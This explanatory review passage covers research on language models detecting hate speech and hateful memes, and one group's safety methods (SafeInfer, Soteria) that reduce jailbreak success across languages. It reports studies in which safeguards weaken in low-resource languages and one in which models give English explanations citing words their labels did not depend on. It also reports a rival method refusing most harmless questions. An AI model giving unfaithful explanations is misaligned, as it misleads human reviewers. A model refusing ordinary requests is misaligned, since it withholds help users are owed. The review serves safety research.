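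Edman and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on HateXplain, using a plain prompt with no definitions. Its macro F1 was 40.8, hardly better than the 39 GPT-3.5 scored with its vanilla prompt in 2023. Their own model scored 69.5, probably partly because, like BERT, it was trained on the same annotators' labels. A low score on this dataset may therefore reflect disagreement over the line between "offensive" and "hate speech" as much as a failure to recognise hate.

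For African languages, the *AfriHate* (2025) study found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored an F1 of 61.9 with instructions alone and 70.8 with 20 labelled examples in the prompt. Adding a few examples may therefore be a simple way to narrow the gap between languages. In English, however, Edman and colleagues could not find a prompt with examples that beat their plain one.

### Irony, confidence and political roles

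In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, an ACL conference paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared models that have strong safety training with "uncensored" ones that have little. They also told the models to answer as people with particular political views. The safety-trained models were more accurate, at 69.0% against 64.1%, and the political roles influenced them less. Their earlier preprint (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2025) put the safety-trained models' accuracy at 78.7%, so the advantage shrank from about 15 points to 5 between versions.

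All the models failed on irony, which fits the problem with implied insults that Roy and colleagues found in 2023. Accuracy also differed sharply between target groups. The models were overconfident too, so their stated certainty was not a reliable sign that an answer was right. Overconfidence undermines a common moderation plan in which software handles the clear cases and people review the uncertain ones, because no person would review an ironic post that a model had confidently misclassified.

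Giving a model a political role can also change which groups it detects hate against. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), two large open models were more sensitive to hate against the left when given a left-wing role, and to hate against the right when given a right-wing one. A moderator would have little reason to assign such a role, but the result shows that a model's threshold for "hate" can change even when the post and the definition stay the same.

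### Who is speaking, and which model is judging

A speaker's dialect can change the label too. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each of 3,000 English sentences in five dialects. The rewriting changed GPT-3.5's label for 20–23% of the sentences and GPT-4-turbo's for 8–11%. Adding a phrase such as "The Indian person said" changed GPT-4-turbo's label only about 2% of the time.

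Those percentages don't measure prejudice directly, because British English caused about as many changes as the other dialects and some of the rewrites altered the meaning. In one, a threat to shoot children became a call for a "British bashing", and the label changed from hateful to not hateful, at least partly because of the rewrite. The direction of the changes is more worrying, because harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled hateful in African-American or Jamaican dialect than in the others.

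Results also depend on the moderation system. The Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania describes a study in which Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million generated sentences through seven systems. The systems were fairly consistent on race, gender and sexual orientation, but less so on groups defined by class, education or shared interests, and they varied widely on statements about Christians. Mistral's moderation system was the most likely to flag a sentence, while GPT-4o and Google's Perspective were more measured. Part of this disagreement may come from policy, since companies differ on whether class or education deserves protection, but users can still see the same post removed on one platform and left up on another.

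None of these newer studies repeats the positive-emoji test, re-examines the false alarms on political opinion and fact-checking, or reports whether models still do so badly on Hindi posts about lower-caste people. The caste result would be easy to check, because the Hindi suite that Edman and colleagues ran in 2026 already contains the caste cases, but they broke down their results only by type of test and not by target group.

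## How does this work connect to memes and to the safety of language models?

The group's meme research follows directly from the 2023 prompt experiment and reuses its design. The group's later research on making language models safe is much more loosely connected to that experiment. Roy and colleagues claimed a connection, writing that the weak points they had found "automatically constitute 'jailbreak' prompts", but they ran no experiment that could show this.

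### Is a misclassified post a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Roy and colleagues never asked a model for such content. They recorded only labels, explanations and target groups, so they could not measure an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. When a model labeled a hateful post "normal", the error harmed nobody by itself.

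Jailbreaks make a model too permissive, so much of the error typology could not describe them. Five of its nine kinds of error are false alarms, in which the model is too strict, such as when it flags a harmless remark about a changed headline. One of the three models, Flan-T5, had been trained to follow instructions rather than to refuse harmful ones, so it had little safety training for a jailbreak to bypass.

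The errors matter more when a model works as a filter, for example by checking posts before they appear on a forum or requests before they reach a chatbot. Missed hate speech then gets through, and false alarms block legitimate speech. In this weaker sense, a post with a slur the model doesn't know does get past a safeguard, but that doesn't show that the same slur would get a chatbot to write abuse. A direct test would compare how often a model refuses two versions of a hateful request, one that it recognises as hateful and one that it doesn't.

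*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory words in Bangla, comes closer to such a test. The models it tested recognised 89% of the words as offensive, yet used them about 93% of the time in the baseline test. They refused 80% of the time for graphically sexual words, but never for insults about class or social standing. Recognising abuse and declining to use it thus seem to be partly separate skills, so fixing the errors in Roy's typology would not necessarily make a model safer to talk to.

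### The same prompts, with pictures

A meme can be hateful even when its picture and caption are each harmless. In *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), including Das, Saha and Mukherjee, tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text together, could recognise such memes from instructions alone. The group has also posted the study under a title beginning *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models*.

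They used the vanilla prompt from Roy and colleagues on its own and with definitions, the meme's text as extracted by software, or both. With each of these four versions, they requested either a label alone or a label and a short explanation, for eight prompts in total. They ran all eight on 2,209 memes from four datasets: Facebook's hateful memes, a set on misogyny, and two sets of "harmful" memes, one about US politics and one about COVID-19. The last two cover more than hate speech, since a meme that defames a politician can count as harmful.

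This design avoids the worst flaw of the 2023 experiment. Extracting a meme's text doesn't require judging the meme, so the added information doesn't reveal the answer.

The five open models were two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, two versions of InstructBLIP, and IDEFICS. All are now obsolete. The larger LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion parameters, did best. These are its macro F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the four datasets and weighted by their size:

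| Added to the prompt | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.47 | 55.89 |
| Definitions | 57.86 | 50.03 |
| The meme's text | 53.70 | 59.26 |
| Both | 62.03 | 49.57 |

A coin toss would score about 50, so even the best result, 62.03, is poor. It also depends heavily on the misogyny dataset, which supplies almost half the memes and on which the model scored 67.55. The model averaged about 57 across the other three datasets. Rizwan and colleagues picked this combination after seeing all the scores, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

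The effects of the prompts were as uneven as they had been for text. Asking for an explanation lowered the larger LLaVA's score by more than 12 points when the prompt included both additions, but raised the smaller LLaVA's by almost four. Some models couldn't reliably do the task. Only one of the eight prompts got one version of InstructBLIP to give a usable label for at least 90% of the memes in every dataset.

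### Covering one part of the image at a time

Rizwan and colleagues then examined 799 memes that the best combination had got wrong. A program divided each meme into 5 to 12 regions of similar pixels. The researchers covered one region at a time with a white patch and asked the model to label the meme again. If the label changed, the covered region had presumably influenced the original answer.

They read through the results by hand and found these common patterns:

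| | Covering some region corrected the label | Covering any region changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | People and apes in the same frame; distorted faces of women; harmless captions with words such as "girlfriend" | Memes that looked hateful to the researchers, despite their human label |
| **Misses** | Crowded images with small text | Hate that needs both picture and caption, such as a cheerful woman beside a joke about dishwashers |

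The false alarms in the first column resemble those for text, where the models flagged posts for mentioning a sensitive subject. The memes about dishwashers resemble the implied insults that the text models missed. But for the harmful memes about politics and COVID-19, Rizwan and colleagues found no regular pattern in the false alarms that a white patch corrected.

They suspected that many apparent false alarms were mistakes in the human labels. Some "not misogynous" memes contained nudity and vulgar words about women's bodies, and the researchers thought the model had been right to flag them. They took its unchanged answers as further support, but this is weak evidence because a model can repeat the same mistake, and one white patch may leave plenty of misleading detail in view. The researchers' own reading of the memes is better evidence, though they knew which labels were in dispute.

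Changed answers are hard to interpret too. Rizwan and colleagues set LLaVA to vary its output randomly, so some labels may have changed by chance. If the model switched its answer by chance one time in ten, covering eight regions one at a time would produce at least one switch in 57% of memes. Running the model repeatedly on the original meme would show how often these chance switches occur. The model also still receives the words of a covered caption unless the researchers delete them from the prompt.

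To sort the errors automatically, Rizwan and colleagues grouped the memes by the similarity of their images and text. The groups partly matched the patterns found by hand. They proposed using this typology to build guardrails, meaning checks around the model, instead of repeatedly retraining it, but they did not build one. A guardrail based on these errors would first need corrected labels, or it might learn to let through the misogynistic memes that the model had rightly flagged.

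### Reducing harmful answers with SafeInfer

The group's safety research concerns what models write. Mukherjee (2025) presented four projects in *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published in April 2025. One found that models that refuse a harmful request in its ordinary form may comply when it is made in a different form. The other three tried to reduce harmful answers in general, across cultures and across languages.

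*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024), presented at AAAI in 2025, is a two-step method for changing how a model behaves while it writes an answer. Somnath Banerjee was Mukherjee's doctoral student at the time.

The first, "safety amplification", nudges the model's internal state towards refusal. The researchers show the model about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers. They record the average activity of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and add it up into one vector, *SV*. When a user asks something, they add a multiple of that vector to the hidden state *h*, the model's internal representation of the text, about a third of the way through its layers:

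h′ = h + γ × SV

The best value of γ was 0.5. The second step, "safety-guided decoding", changes how the model chooses each next word. The researchers train a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then lower the scores of words that this copy favours.

For example, suppose the main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the harmful copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. SafeInfer takes the larger number for each word, 0.9 and 0.4, and rescales them to add to 1, giving about 0.69 and 0.31. It multiplies these by 0.99 and subtracts the results from the main model's probabilities. "Sure" ends up at about −0.09 and "Sorry" at about 0.10, so the answer begins with "Sorry".

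The second step does most of the work. These are attack success rates for Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, on three sets of harmful questions:

| | Original model | First step only | Second step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Mistral, which has weaker safety training, still answered 22% of the AdvBench questions, down from 65%, and 48% of the TechHazardQA questions, down from 72%. Llama-2's general knowledge score barely changed, and its rate of refusing harmless questions rose only from 17.8% to 20.1%. A rival method raised that rate to 80.3%, which would make a chatbot safe mainly by making it too restrictive to be useful.

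The most impressive result, a fall from 21.6% to 1.1% on the group's own HarmEval questions, deserves less weight because Banerjee and colleagues also drew on HarmEval for the safe examples and for training the harmful copy. The other five test sets don't have this problem.

### Soteria and the cultural-harm dataset

SafeInfer needs extra computation for every word. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's weights once, language by language. They first used simple translated tasks, such as naming a country's capital, to find the attention heads that matter most in each language. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, restored one head's normal activity, and measured how much this helped the model recover the right answer.

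Next they trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the copy's. The difference, called the "harm vector", shows how the weights change as a model becomes more harmful. They kept only the parts of the vector belonging to the selected heads and subtracted a multiple of these parts from the original model, which changes about 3% of its parameters.

In the talk, Mukherjee said attack success fell from about 60% to around 10% across languages, but Banerjee and colleagues report smaller gains in the paper. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, attack success fell by 40–60% in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Spanish. In Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, it fell by only 15–30% and rarely went below 40%.

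Even those figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's table for a variant that adjusts the same heads in every language. In the text, the original rates for the three low-resource languages are often above 60%, but the highest in the table is 52%. Averaged over the four models, the table's rates fall from 29% to 13% in the five high-resource languages and from 26% to 17% in the three low-resource ones. In both the text and the table, Soteria helps least where training text is scarce. On the group's own test set, the variant also made Phi-3.5, the smallest of the four models, more harmful in five of the 12 languages.

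*Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024), which the group presented at NAACL in 2025, covers harm that depends on local norms. It contributes two datasets. One tests models with scenarios in which an answer might misrepresent a culture or violate its values. The other records preferences between answers, based on feedback from annotators of different backgrounds, for use in further training. Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), counts 12 main cultures in the test set and reports that two kinds of preference training lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama.

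### How close are the two lines of research?

The safety methods, SafeInfer and Soteria, build on other researchers' technique for finding the attention heads that matter for a task, rather than on the error typology. SafeInfer also adapts an existing way of combining the outputs of several models. Neither SafeInfer nor Soteria cites the hate speech studies, and Mukherjee's talk doesn't mention them. The meme study does cite Roy and colleagues for its prompt design.

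Some people worked on both. Besides the safety papers, Banerjee wrote *InfFeed* (2023), on improving models at subjective tasks, with Mukherjee, Saha and Binny Mathew. Saha and Mathew also co-wrote HateXplain. Banerjee's thesis consists of other research, including SafeInfer and Soteria, and lists *InfFeed* separately.

Hate speech is also one of many categories of harm in the safety tests. SafeInfer cut the share of harmful answers to one set of questions about hate speech and discrimination from 25% to 0% for Llama-2 and from 52% to 18% for Mistral. Soteria's test set has 25 hate speech prompts per language. These tests measure whether a model will write hate speech, which Roy's experiment did not measure.

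Safety research also needs classifiers. To build their own test sets, Banerjee and colleagues kept only questions that Google's Perspective classifier scored as highly toxic, although Perspective had done poorly on the group's Hindi tests in 2022. A politely worded request for something dangerous might score low and be excluded, which would leave mostly blunt requests in the test sets.

A classifier also decides whether an attack succeeded. GPT-4 judged SafeInfer's answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with it more than 93% of the time. GPT-4o judged Soteria's answers in 12 languages. Agreement on English tests is weak evidence that a judge is accurate in Telugu, and Das and colleagues had found ChatGPT far less accurate at judging Hindi posts than English ones. If a judge misses harm in one language, the model looks safer in that language than it is. The mistakes recorded in the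 hate speech studies could distort safety results in this way, although no one in the group has measured by how much.

### Explaining a Hindi label in English

The closest connection so far is *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, May 2026), which uses HateXplain and cites Soteria. It examines what happens when a model reads a post in one language and explains its decision in another. A company might do this so that English-speaking staff can review decisions about Hindi posts.

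The researchers translated HateXplain and two datasets for other tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave a label, copied the words that supported it, and wrote a short explanation. Only the language of the explanation changed, and the supporting words always came from the original post.

To test whether a label depended on the words the model cited, the researchers masked them and asked for the label again. Masking changed Llama's label for 88% of the Chinese HateXplain posts when the explanations were in Chinese, but for only 68% when they were in English, so with English explanations the model more often cited words that its decision didn't depend on. Switching to English explanations lowered this percentage in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, though Llama's drop for Hindi hate speech was tiny, from 82.0% to 80.4%.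 Accuracy stayed within one percentage point, so a company that checked only the labels wouldn't notice the change.

In one Chinese example, a post called a group trash, using a slur. When the model explained its label in Chinese, it cited the slur, and masking the cited words changed the label from hate speech to offensive. When it explained the label in English, it cited the post's general hostility instead of the slur, and masking what it cited did not change the label. A reviewer reading the English explanation would have seen a plausible reason that was probably not the one behind the label.

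Banerjee and colleagues also conclude that when a model explains its hate speech judgments in English, the words it cites match human highlights less well. However, the match improved in four of their eight comparisons and worsened in the other four. They suggest that slang and cultural references are lost in English, but these posts were written in English and then machine-translated. The Hindi and Telugu posts for which Rehman and colleagues collected human rationales would give a fairer test.

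### The group's position on multilingual safety

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) present the group's general view that safety training in English doesn't reliably transfer to other languages. They argue that safeguards weaken sharply in low-resource languages and in text that mixes languages, and that corrections made in English often fail to carry over. They also argue that a model can cause cultural harm even when its toxicity scores look acceptable. They recommend making small adjustments to model weights, as in Soteria, using local test data, and involving communities in defining harm.

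The paper summarises earlier findings, and the group's own evidence for the first claim is mixed. In Soteria's table, the unmodified models answered harmful requests slightly less often in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. Mistral answered only 5% of the harmful requests in Telugu, perhaps because it could hardly write the language rather than because it was safe. Google Translate may also have garbled some requests, since the researchers used it to make the Hindi, Tamil and Telugu versions that MultiJail lacks.

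*IndicSafe* (2026) provides independent support without that last weakness, because native speakers translated its prompts into 12 South Asian languages, keeping the intent rather than the literal wording. The study also found that safety training did not carry over reliably from one language to another.
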